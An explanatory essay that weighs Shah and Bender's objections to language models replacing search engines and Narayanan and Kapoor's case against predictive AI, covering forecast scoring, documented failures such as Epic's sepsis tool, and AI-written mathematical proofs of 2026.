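# AI ethics scholars' doubts about language models as answer engines and AI as a predictor

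## The critics and the systems they doubt

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, both of the University of Washington, argue that language models should not replace search engines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote together at Princeton University, argue that AI products for predicting what will happen to individual people mostly do not work. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can then generate text in reply to a prompt. As of late 2026, people also ask language models for the probabilities of elections, interest-rate decisions and other public events, and for advice based on those probabilities. Neither pair wrote mainly about this use, so it is unclear how far their doubts apply to it.

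### Google's proposals of 2021

Shah works on information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Bender is a linguist who was already known as a critic of large models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model is too big. They urged developers to weigh environmental and financial costs first and to document their training data instead of taking in everything on the web.

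A year later, in *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) criticized the use of language models as answer engines. They were responding to three developments at Google in 2021.

The most detailed was "Rethinking Search", a paper by Donald Metzler and colleagues. They imagined a system that would answer questions directly, as an expert might. Such a system is an answer engine, which replies with generated text, whereas a search engine returns a list of sources. Metzler and colleagues did not claim they could build it yet, and set out a dozen open problems. The model would have to learn which terms go with which documents, and handle keyword queries, questions and summaries alike. It would also have to cite its sources, stop making things up, handle arithmetic and time, and keep up as the documents changed.

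The other two were closer to products, though the public knew less about them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, at the company's developer conference. Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of search, described a system called MUM (Multitask Unified Model) in a blog post. In his example, a hiker who has climbed Mt. Adams asks what to do differently for Mt. Fuji, or uploads a photo of boots and asks whether they are suitable. Google promoted MUM as a way to answer such questions without a string of separate searches.

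Shah and Bender call all of this "the Google proposals", though they grant that it was never a single plan and that the details were sketchy. The common element they saw was a conversational interface with a language model at its core. They object that a language model has no access to what its words mean, and that ready-made answers keep people from comparing sources, which is how they learn to judge them. Both also criticized existing search engines. Bender told UW News (2022) that advertising shapes results in ways users cannot see, and Shah said that search engines keep feeding people whatever confirms their beliefs.

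The paper's targets were a research vision, a stage demonstration and a blog post, which affects how much weight it carries. Shah and Bender had no finished answer engine to test, so they could not measure how often one went wrong. They argued from linguistics and from earlier research on how people search. The products came later, and by 2024 Google was placing generated "AI Overviews" in its search results. In Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, reviewer Elizabeth Quill describes asking Google for oceans in the solar system that are not water. The overview suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn known for its saltwater ocean.

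### "AI Snake Oil"

The book Quill was reviewing began as a talk. In 2019 Narayanan, a computer scientist, spoke on "How to recognize AI snake oil", and the slides went viral. Kapoor, who had worked on machine learning at Facebook, was then taking a course on the limits of prediction in social settings, which Narayanan taught with a colleague. The two began working together and defined snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". In Princeton Engineering's interview *'AI Snake Oil'*, Kapoor gives the example of hiring software advertised as able to predict from a 30-second video how well a candidate would do a job.

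In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask the reader to imagine a world whose only word for bikes, cars, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "AI" causes the same confusion, above all between generative AI (systems that produce text or images, such as ChatGPT) and predictive AI, their name for systems that predict people's future outcomes to guide decisions about them. A court may consult a predictive system when it sets bail. An insurer may use one to predict that a patient needs exactly 17 days in hospital, and Narayanan says there are horror stories of patients who lost coverage on the predicted day while they still needed care. In their academic work, the pair use a narrower term, predictive optimization,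 for machine learning that predicts individuals' futures and whose predictions inform decisions about them.

In the book, they write that predictive AI "not only does not work today, but will likely never work", and they blame the inherent difficulty of predicting human behavior. Narayanan was more measured when he spoke to Princeton Engineering. He said that prediction is hard, that AI does not change that, and that people should be skeptical and cautious about using it, which still leaves room for some use. A single well-documented tool that improves decisions would count against the book's claim but not against the advice in the interview.

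### An answer, a risk score and a forecast

An answer engine responds with text to questions such as "What should I do differently to prepare for Mt. Fuji?" Predictive AI responds to questions such as "Will this defendant fail to show up for trial?" with a score that helps an official decide what happens to that person. An AI forecaster, which developers usually build on a language model, gives probabilities for public events, such as whether the central bank will cut interest rates in March. *Situating Search* is about answer engines, and the strongest claims in *AI Snake Oil* are about predictive AI. Anyone who uses either work against AI forecasters has to argue that its criticisms also apply to those systems.

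The vehicle analogy does not settle the matter, because an AI forecaster fits badly into the book's categories. It uses generative technology to make predictions, so it could in principle have the weaknesses of both kinds of AI, or of neither.

Part of Shah and Bender's objection concerns what people lose when one answer replaces a list of sources. That applies to forecasts too if people take the number and stop reading, but someone would have to check whether they do. The other part concerns reliability. In *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, Emily Bender (2024) wrote that a language model used in place of search gives correct answers only by chance. This claim can be tested in forecasting, because every question eventually resolves and a system that was merely lucky would not stay ahead of good human forecasters over hundreds of questions.

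Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies more closely to election forecasting, since elections are also human behavior, but it still doesn't fully carry over. An election adds up millions of choices, so many individual accidents cancel out, and pollsters ask voters beforehand. Nothing comparable exists for predicting whether one defendant will appear in court on a given date. The tools also differ. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of the roughly 50 applications of predictive optimization they had collected in earlier work rely on decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked features. A poor record for such tools is little direct evidence about a system that can read current news.

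They would reply that the limit lies in the world and that a better tool will not remove it. They make this case in the book's third chapter, which they summarize in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Weather prediction has improved steadily, they argue, but the same progress cannot carry over to people's lives, the success of books and films, or pandemics. Pandemics and box-office hits are public matters of the kind forecasters try to predict, so the book's argument applies to forecasting too. In the Knight essay they go further and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. That claim is directly about AI forecasters, so it does not have to be inferred from cases such as bail decisions.

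### How far the critics differ

It is tempting to treat the four as one camp of skeptics. On generative AI they are far apart, and the distance has grown.

Bender rejects language models as a way to access information. In the 2024 newsletter post, Bender wrote that even a chatbot that reliably got the right answer would be a terrible technology for this purpose, and that having it search the web first does not fix the problem. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. The notes to Techtonic's radio interview *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) describe the book as a guide to seeing through the hype and pushing back on it.

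In 2026 Bender stated the position more broadly, and perhaps hardened it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing label since its first use in a 1950s grant proposal. In a lecture that February, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use "AI" in teaching and scholarship. In August, in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), Bender and Muldowney criticized people who acknowledge the harms of these systems but still want room for responsible use. They call that middle ground "untenable", and ask how users who claim to verify every output and to be losing no skills would know.

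Bender and Muldowney do not object to every use of language models as components. They praise optical character recognition, software that turns images of text into text, and note that it improves with better language models. They advise separating the technologies that companies sell as "AI" and judging each alone. That works well for protein-structure programs and chess engines, but less well for a modern language model, because the same model can translate, summarize, answer questions and produce forecasts. They concede that generative systems can approximate character recognition, but deny that this justifies using them.

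Narayanan and Kapoor also write that ChatGPT is very good at sounding convincing and that its training contains no source of truth, but they draw a milder conclusion. Kapoor told Princeton Engineering that generative AI had been improving at a very impressive rate and expressed hope about its place in many professionals' daily work. In April 2025 they published the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They argue that new methods change society only after someone turns them into products and organizations rearrange themselves around those products, which takes decades. They point out that large productivity gains from electricity came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had redesigned their factories.

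Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that technical progress in AI is easier to predict than its social effects. They cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, on what 2026 would look like. The essay was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers pursue resilience, the capacity to react to what nobody foresaw, rather than the "false comfort of prediction".

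In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit research organization, with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will hold back its effects. They disagree equally with people who expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles and with people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. They do not name Bender, but her advice to scholars is closer to the second group's position than to STABL's.

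Some critics regard all this as a retreat. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the label and finds its rhetoric very different from that of the 2024 book. The tone has certainly changed, but the case against predictive AI seems to be the same. The Knight essay repeats it and uses it as evidence that cautious fields adopt new methods slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the change as a shift in focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future.

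Kapoor and colleagues still doubt AI's ability to do long, open-ended tasks. They see a growing gap between these and tasks where a computer can easily verify success, on which AI has advanced rapidly. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Forecasting falls between the two kinds of task. The outcome settles each question beyond dispute, but only after weeks or months, and choosing which questions to ask is open-ended.

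### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts of public events is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it does not (0.7 squared). Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the event.

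Overconfidence makes the score much worse. Suppose a forecaster says 70% about a group of events, and 70% of them happen. The average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A bolder forecaster who says 90% about the same events averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Someone who says 50% every time gets the same score, even though the bolder forecaster knows the events are more likely than not.

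Scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared. If 95% of the events in a set happen, anyone who predicts 95% for every event will average about 0.05 without any special skill. Forecasters can be ranked fairly only if they answered the same questions at the same time.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a limit on what such a score can measure. To score a forecast, someone has to word the question so that nobody can dispute the outcome, which tends to make the question narrow. They cite a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which the platform defined by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so watered down that the answer reveals little about AI's effects.

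For predictive AI, researchers more often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In pretrial prediction, for example, it is the chance that a defendant who later misses trial is ranked above one who turns up. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so halving every probability a tool gives would not change its AUC but would change its Brier score.

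## Why Shah and Bender oppose replacing search with generated answers

Shah and Bender call their objection about meaning technical and their objection about ready-made answers conceptual. The two need separate tests, since evidence against one may not weaken the other. Shah and Bender consider the conceptual objection more important, and it has also held up better.

### Form without meaning

The technical argument comes from a 2020 paper that Bender wrote with Alexander Koller of Saarland University. It starts from an old idea in linguistics, that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form (a sound or a written word) with a meaning. Someone who has learned the pairs can read a sentence and work out what the writer meant. A language model gets only the forms, because its training data is text. Bender and Koller argue that a machine cannot learn what is not in its data, so no amount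 of text will teach it what the text means. Bender has presented the paper with slides that draw a comparison with babies, who need interaction and do not learn a language from television or radio alone.

Chatbots seem to understand, Bender argues, because readers supply the meaning themselves. Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that we interpret words so fast we can hardly see the form without the meaning, as reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. For the same reason, Shah and Bender object even to the common complaint that language models make things up. In their view, a model generates a plausible string whether its output is true or false.

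Shah and Bender say Metzler and colleagues made a "category error" by treating arithmetic as an unsolved problem for language models, because nobody designed word prediction to do arithmetic. They write that when a model gets a sum right, it has happened to put together relevant strings from its training data, and that "No reasoning is involved". They accept that what models learn about word patterns can make them extremely useful parts of larger systems.

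### The proofs of November 2026

The claim about reasoning was very hard to defend by late 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the rows of the grid are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of an n × n grid. The conjecture says there is none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed eventually outgrows every polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof shows that this number grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. This is enough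 because any polynomial n^k can be written as exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes any fixed multiple of log n.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically. Aaronson regards this as a much higher standard than journals normally require. The same post mentions three computer scientists who had just published a faster algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. They said AI had generated the main ideas "entirely" and that they had then verified and simplified the result. A few days earlier, an AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis had run to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026) titled his post about it *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joke at the expense of Bender's best-known phrase.

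No training text contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. Even if the models only recombined strings, producing valid proofs of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is what people normally call reasoning. Bender attributes correct answers to chance, but chance cannot explain proofs this long, because too many steps could go wrong.

Part of the 2020 argument survives. Lean also works on form alone, checking whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules without using the meaning of terms such as "permanent". A defender of the argument could therefore say that mathematics is a special case in which form is enough, because nothing inside a proof depends on outside facts such as whether a telephone number still works. That is a fair point, but it is a much narrower claim than "no reasoning".

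The premise has also weakened, because developers no longer train these models only on found text. In a sequel, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender themselves describe how developers adjust models with human feedback. A person's judgment that one answer is better than another adds information that the raw text does not contain.

*Envisioning Information Access Systems* also contains the nearest thing to a reply, though it predates these proofs. Shah and Bender write that the most compelling use of ChatGPT they had seen was writing computer code. They class this as a kind of machine translation, because the user's request already describes what the code should do, and running the code is a fairly good check. Lean also provides a check, but a request to prove an open conjecture does not describe the proof, so translation does not explain what happened in November.

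DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to machine proofs on different grounds in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that people cannot keep up with so many manuscripts. That would be a problem even if every manuscript were correct. Shah and Bender's conceptual argument has the same structure but concerns everyday questions.

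### What people do when they search

Metzler and colleagues described expert-quality answers as a long-promised goal of the field. Shah and Bender call this goal "a technologist's dream" and reply that Metzler's team cites no evidence of anyone asking for it. Users do want speed, though. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* cites a survey of more than 1,300 online workers in which 61% could not envision a search engine that gave up speed for better results.

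Some searches are requests for a fact, such as the height of Mt. Fuji. But someone preparing to climb it may not know what they need to ask, and they find out partly by looking around. Shah and Bender describe this variety using a scheme from Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, who sorted information seeking strategies by four two-way choices.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
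| Method | Searching for a known item | Scanning a list |
| Goal | Selecting an item that meets some criterion | Learning what there is |
| Retrieval | Specifying the item in advance | Recognizing it on sight |
| Resource | The item itself | Information about the item, such as who published it |

If any option can go with any other, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies, and people switch between them in the middle of a task. Someone buying a mattress may not know the usual price at first. They scan, recognize a few mattresses that seem suitable, and only then can specify a price and firmness. A direct answer to "What is the best mattress?" skips the stage where the buyer works out what "best" means for them.

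The scheme is a useful checklist but weak evidence that language models fail. Shah told UW News that he and Bender had gone through the 16 possibilities and that a language model would fail at most of them. The paper discusses only five, using imagined searches, and Shah and Bender call their matching of users' intentions to strategies subjective.

### The advice nurse

Their best example is based on a real event in March 2020, when a friend who needed medical attention but was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room texted Bender for help. According to UW News, Bender searched Google for a 24-hour advice nurse, saw a number for the University of Washington among the extracts at the top of the page, and forwarded it. The friend waited on hold for a long time, then learned that the nurse could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan.

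In their paper, Shah and Bender consider the query "What is the number of a 24-hour advice nurse?" from someone in the United States who does not know that the answer depends on their hospital or insurance plan. They compare three ways of handling it.

A librarian has probably heard the question before. They ask which provider and plan the person has, then look for the line that serves those patients.

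A conventional search engine returns many pages that advertise an advice nurse, without asking the user any questions. The pages' web addresses include the names of different hospitals and insurers. These visible names give the user a chance to realize that the choice matters, though Shah and Bender admit that the user may miss the clue.

In 2022, Shah and Bender imagined a dialogue agent that would write a sentence containing what looked like a phone number, but might not be a real one. The agent might link to a page about advice nurses, though not necessarily the page the number came from, and it probably would not mention who is allowed to call. They explain that such pages say "you" can call at any time, and that the model lacks the context showing that "you" means that hospital's patients.

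The number Bender found in 2020 was genuine, and an ordinary search engine had copied it from a web page, so the incident does not depend on the theory about form and meaning. A true statement became useless without the page that showed whom it was for, and a careful user who had picked a reputable institution did not notice.

Shah and Bender give the example of someone at risk of losing their home who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and some predatory organizations. An agent could blend any of these into one reply. Even if every sentence were accurate, the tenant would not see the kinds of help they could choose from, and would be less able to recognize a predatory organization.

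### How an agent restricts the user

Shah and Bender conclude from these cases that a conversational agent gives people less flexibility than a keyword search box, even though it appears to give them more.

One reason is that an answer sounds final and, unlike a link, doesn't encourage the user to look further. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which around 40 million people speak. A person would have objected to the question, because answering it means accepting that some language is the ugliest.

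A blended answer also hides the range of sources. Metzler and colleagues proposed giving several views on controversial queries, but Shah and Bender think this is not enough. Users also need to know how much support each view has and what kind of source it comes from, or a fringe idea will look as respectable as a well-supported one. Sometimes the generated text is false, which misleads users in ways that are hard to recover from.

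Shah and Bender argue that a single answer in a disembodied voice gives users no starting point for questioning bias, whereas a page of search results at least lets them ask where the results come from and what is missing. They do not claim that search engines are neutral, since Safiya Noble, who studies the internet, had documented that searches for "Black girls" returned links to pornography.

Shah and Bender concede that an agent can help people who know exactly what they want, as in simple lookup, except on dangerous topics. They borrow an example from other researchers, in which a person on the painkiller OxyContin asks how many drinks they can have that evening.

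Shah and Bender expected companies to go ahead anyway, so they asked them to tell users about a system's limits, source texts, biases and the commercial pressures on it, and to offer a way to seek redress. For the longer term, they want search tools that support all 16 strategies and the moves between them, show their sources clearly, and are under democratic control. They admit that existing search engines don't meet this standard either. In *Information Access as a Public Good*, Bender (2024) put libraries at the center of the remedy and argued that democracy requires shared governance as well as broad access. But most of the conceptual argument would still apply to an answer engine run by a public library.

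### Damage to the web

The 2022 paper is mostly about the person searching, while *Envisioning Information Access Systems* also considers the effect on everyone else. It treats the web as an ecosystem in which readers look for sources they can trust and publishers try to earn that trust. Synthetic text spreads through that ecosystem and makes both harder.

Bender shared a picture of a baby peacock on Facebook in August 2023, and friends pointed out that it was fake. When Bender then searched Google to see what the chicks really look like, the same picture and others like it appeared prominently in the results. The author Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that were probably made with AI. They also appeared on her profile on Goodreads, a site for readers.

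Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's output within days of the chatbot's release in November 2022. The answers were often wrong but looked good, and thousands of them had swamped the volunteers who check quality. The company later reversed the ban, the moderators went on strike, and a fairly strict policy returned.

A search engine can also drop context without a language model. In 2021, Google showed a list from a University of Utah page about seizures but left out the words "Do not:" that preceded it, so the warnings appeared as instructions.

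The sequel recommends "friction" as a remedy, meaning a small amount of effort that gives users the chance to question what they find and learn from it. The evidence of harm consists of individual cases, and in several of them people put the synthetic material online themselves. These cases show that easily produced text and images can pollute the web, but they are much weaker evidence of how much answer engines add to the problem, compared with spammers who would use the same models whether or not Google changed its search page.

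### What has changed since 2022

The agent in the nurse example answers from memory, but deployed systems now usually search first. *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents*, by a Microsoft author, describes this method, called retrieval-augmented generation. The model turns the user's request into search queries, a search engine returns current pages, and the model writes an answer from those pages with links. Systems can also ask clarifying questions. The article presents agents as a complement to search engines, which suits Shah and Bender better than replacement does. It concedes that agents still make errors and take some control away from the searcher.

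These changes fix a good deal in the nurse example. A system that has just read the hospital's page can copy a real number from it, and the link shows whose number it is. If the system first asks about the person's insurance plan, it does what the librarian did. In 2022 Shah and Bender wrote that a dialogue agent would need "science-fiction level advances" to take a librarian's place. That now looks wrong for this query at least, although an agent that can ask the right question may still not ask it.

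Bender was unimpressed by retrieval, telling a Harvey Mudd audience that "Paper mache of good data is still paper mache", according to The Student Life. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* takes the more measured view that showing the source documents reduces the risk somewhat, but that only user studies can establish how often people click through to check. The problem in the eviction example is also harder to fix, because an agent that lists five organizations with links has still chosen and described them, and a tenant who trusts the descriptions has little reason to look further. A ranked page of results also reflects choices, so the difference is one of degree.

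Audits can measure how often deployed answer engines go wrong. Reviewers put a set of questions to an engine, check each answer against the facts, and check whether the cited pages support it. This tests reliability better than any theory of meaning does. The result depends heavily on which questions the reviewers choose. It is also little help in choosing between an answer engine and an ordinary search engine unless someone tries the same questions on both, because search engines also return false pages alongside true ones.

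An audit of answers also cannot show whether users open the links, notice a mistake, or would have found something more useful by browsing. Even a perfect score would not count against the conceptual argument, which has to be tested with experiments on people. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* cites one experiment that gives some evidence against it. In that 2016 study of 89 adults, a third of those with low health literacy found a suitable clinical trial with help from a conversational agent, and none did with the regular search engine alone. The agent was older than the systems in dispute, but the result suggests that a list of sources is of little use to people who cannot yet navigate it.

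## What the record of predictive AI shows

Unlike Shah and Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor could examine finished products, because courts, hospitals, lenders and employers had been using predictive AI for years. According to Science News, their book covers tools for predicting academic success, crime, disease, welfare fraud and civil wars. They write that most AI snake oil is found in predictive AI.

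Much of the groundwork is in *Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 study by Wang, Kapoor and two colleagues. They went through 387 news reports, papers, web pages and modeling contests and found 47 applications that seemed to fit their definition of predictive optimization. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions fits the definition. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score does not, and neither does one whose model imitates past admissions officers.

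### Eight systems and seven flaws

From the 47, they picked eight systems that were still in use, had enough documentation to study, and made important decisions about many people. The table shows what each system is meant to predict and what its model predicts in practice.

| System | Meant to predict | Predicts in practice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court | Release or bail |
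| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Interview or job offer |
| Navigate | Dropping out of school | For example, enrollment until next fall | Extra help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
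| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | An assessment of high risk | Welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Place in a care program |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

The difference between the middle columns is one of the seven flaws. Developers can rarely measure the outcome they care about, so they predict a related outcome that they can measure, such as arrests instead of crimes.

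The data also tends to come from the wrong people. Upstart, for example, can learn about repayment only from people who got a loan. Even with the right data, some events are hard to predict, such as crimes committed on impulse.

Three more flaws concern the people being scored. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that indicates the same risk in both groups cannot also have the same false alarm rate in both. People need explanations and a way to appeal, but providing these uses up much of the money the system was supposed to save. People also adapt to what the system measures. COMPAS, for example, asks defendants whether they agree that some people deserve rough treatment, and defendants can easily guess which answer will lower their score.

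The last flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, tutoring will not help a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system, including all seven for Velogica, and attribute this largely to secrecy and a lack of research. Secrecy and missing research are good reasons to demand more information, but they do not show that the hidden systems are flawed.

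Secrecy is a particular problem in hiring. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) writes that vendors advertise bias audits of their machine-learning tools but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, digitally adding a bookshelf to the background gave the same candidate a much higher score.

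The study also covers only eight systems, chosen for their impact, so it can show that the flaws recur but not how common or severe they are across all such systems. In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post announcing the study, Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless say that the whole category is "likely similarly flawed" because the flaws come from steps every developer has to take. That is plausible, but it is an argument from how the systems work, not from a count of flawed systems. The study does not score the human officials these systems assist or replace, who may share several of the flaws.

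Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it, and they supply 27 questions to ask. The study supports this conclusion much better than it supports the book's claim that predictive AI "will likely never work".

### Three failures

The best-known case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a large American health technology company, sold the tool ready-made to hospitals and claimed an AUC (the chance of ranking a patient who gets sepsis above one who does not) of 0.76 to 0.83. After hundreds of hospitals had installed it, a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. Liu, Raji and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, note in their 2025 working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while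 raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version and built a new one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same systems. Epic could therefore fix a good deal of the problem, but when the hospitals set the alarm to catch 60% of cases,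 only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the tool saved lives. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

Sepsis is also a poor test of the book's point about human behavior, since an infection is not a behavior.

Optum's ImpactPro helps decide which patients get extra care. It predicts their healthcare costs, which are easy to find in billing records, and treats high costs as a sign of need. But people who have trouble seeing a doctor cost less than equally ill people who don't. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A tool like this can predict costs very accurately and still choose the wrong patients, so checking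 its cost predictions would not reveal the problem.

The most damaging case was in the Netherlands, which began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud in 2013. The algorithm led to false accusations against 30,000 parents and debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, according to Wang and colleagues. Many decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to get them corrected. The prime minister and the cabinet eventually resigned.

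This was not one of the eight systems. It is also weak evidence about prediction, because fraud is something a person has already done. Narayanan treats it as a failure to give people explanations and appeals. Officials could have done similar harm without an algorithm if nobody had been able to challenge them.

### The same label in a different place

A tool can also go wrong in a new place, even if it ranks people as well as before. The following example uses invented numbers.

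Suppose a developer builds a tool in a place where 5% of released defendants reoffend, or 500 out of 10,000. The tool labels 1,000 people "high risk", and 200 of them (20%) reoffend. It correctly labels 40% of the reoffenders and wrongly labels about 8.4% of those who don't reoffend (800 out of 9,500).

Now suppose a county where only 0.5% of people reoffend adopts the tool. Out of 10,000 people there, 50 reoffend. If the tool separates people as well as before, it labels 20 of those 50 "high risk", along with about 838 of the other 9,950. Only about 2.3% of the 858 people with that label reoffend. A judge who has learned that the label means a 20% chance of reoffending will jail many people for no good reason. The AUC is the same in both places, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

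Something similar seems to have happened with the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool built on cases from 300 jurisdictions. In the developers' data, 7% of people with the highest violence score were arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* looked at Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Fewer than 1% of released defendants flagged for violence there faced a new violent charge, less than a tenth of the rate in the developers' data.

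Wang and colleagues describe this as a tenfold difference in the base rate, but it is a difference among people flagged as high risk. The Appeal does not compare the overall rates. The low figure also excludes the more than half of Cook County's "high risk" defendants who were never released before their cases ended, and who may have been more dangerous. Still, the flag was a poor predictor of violence among released defendants, since about 1% of those flagged were rearrested for violence, compared with half of 1% of the others.

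### How predictable a life is

All these cases could simply involve bad products, which would not support the book's claim that the limit on prediction lies in people's lives. The main test of that claim is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

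The organizers used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, whether the family was evicted or faced material hardship, and whether the main caregiver was laid off or took job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families while building their models, and the organizers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

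The score was R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best models reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, along with an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams used widely varying methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

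This is strong evidence that sophisticated methods could not predict these outcomes well from this particular dataset. Salganik and colleagues claim no more than that, and say predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the group of people. The dataset was also small for machine learning, and it left out genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. The low scores are also hard to compare with one another, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* explains, because the outcomes were not equally common. In the training data, 6% of families were evicted, while 23% of caregivers took job training.

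Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, again including Kapoor, used much more data in *Births are difficult to predict* (2026). They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset was a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other was government records on about 6 million people, including their income, jobs, homes and relatives.

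They scored the entries with F1, which combines the share of new parents a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best model using government records got 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked had one. A language model tuned on life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, which used an older method. More data would probably not have helped much, because the winning model barely improved after its first 100,000 training cases.

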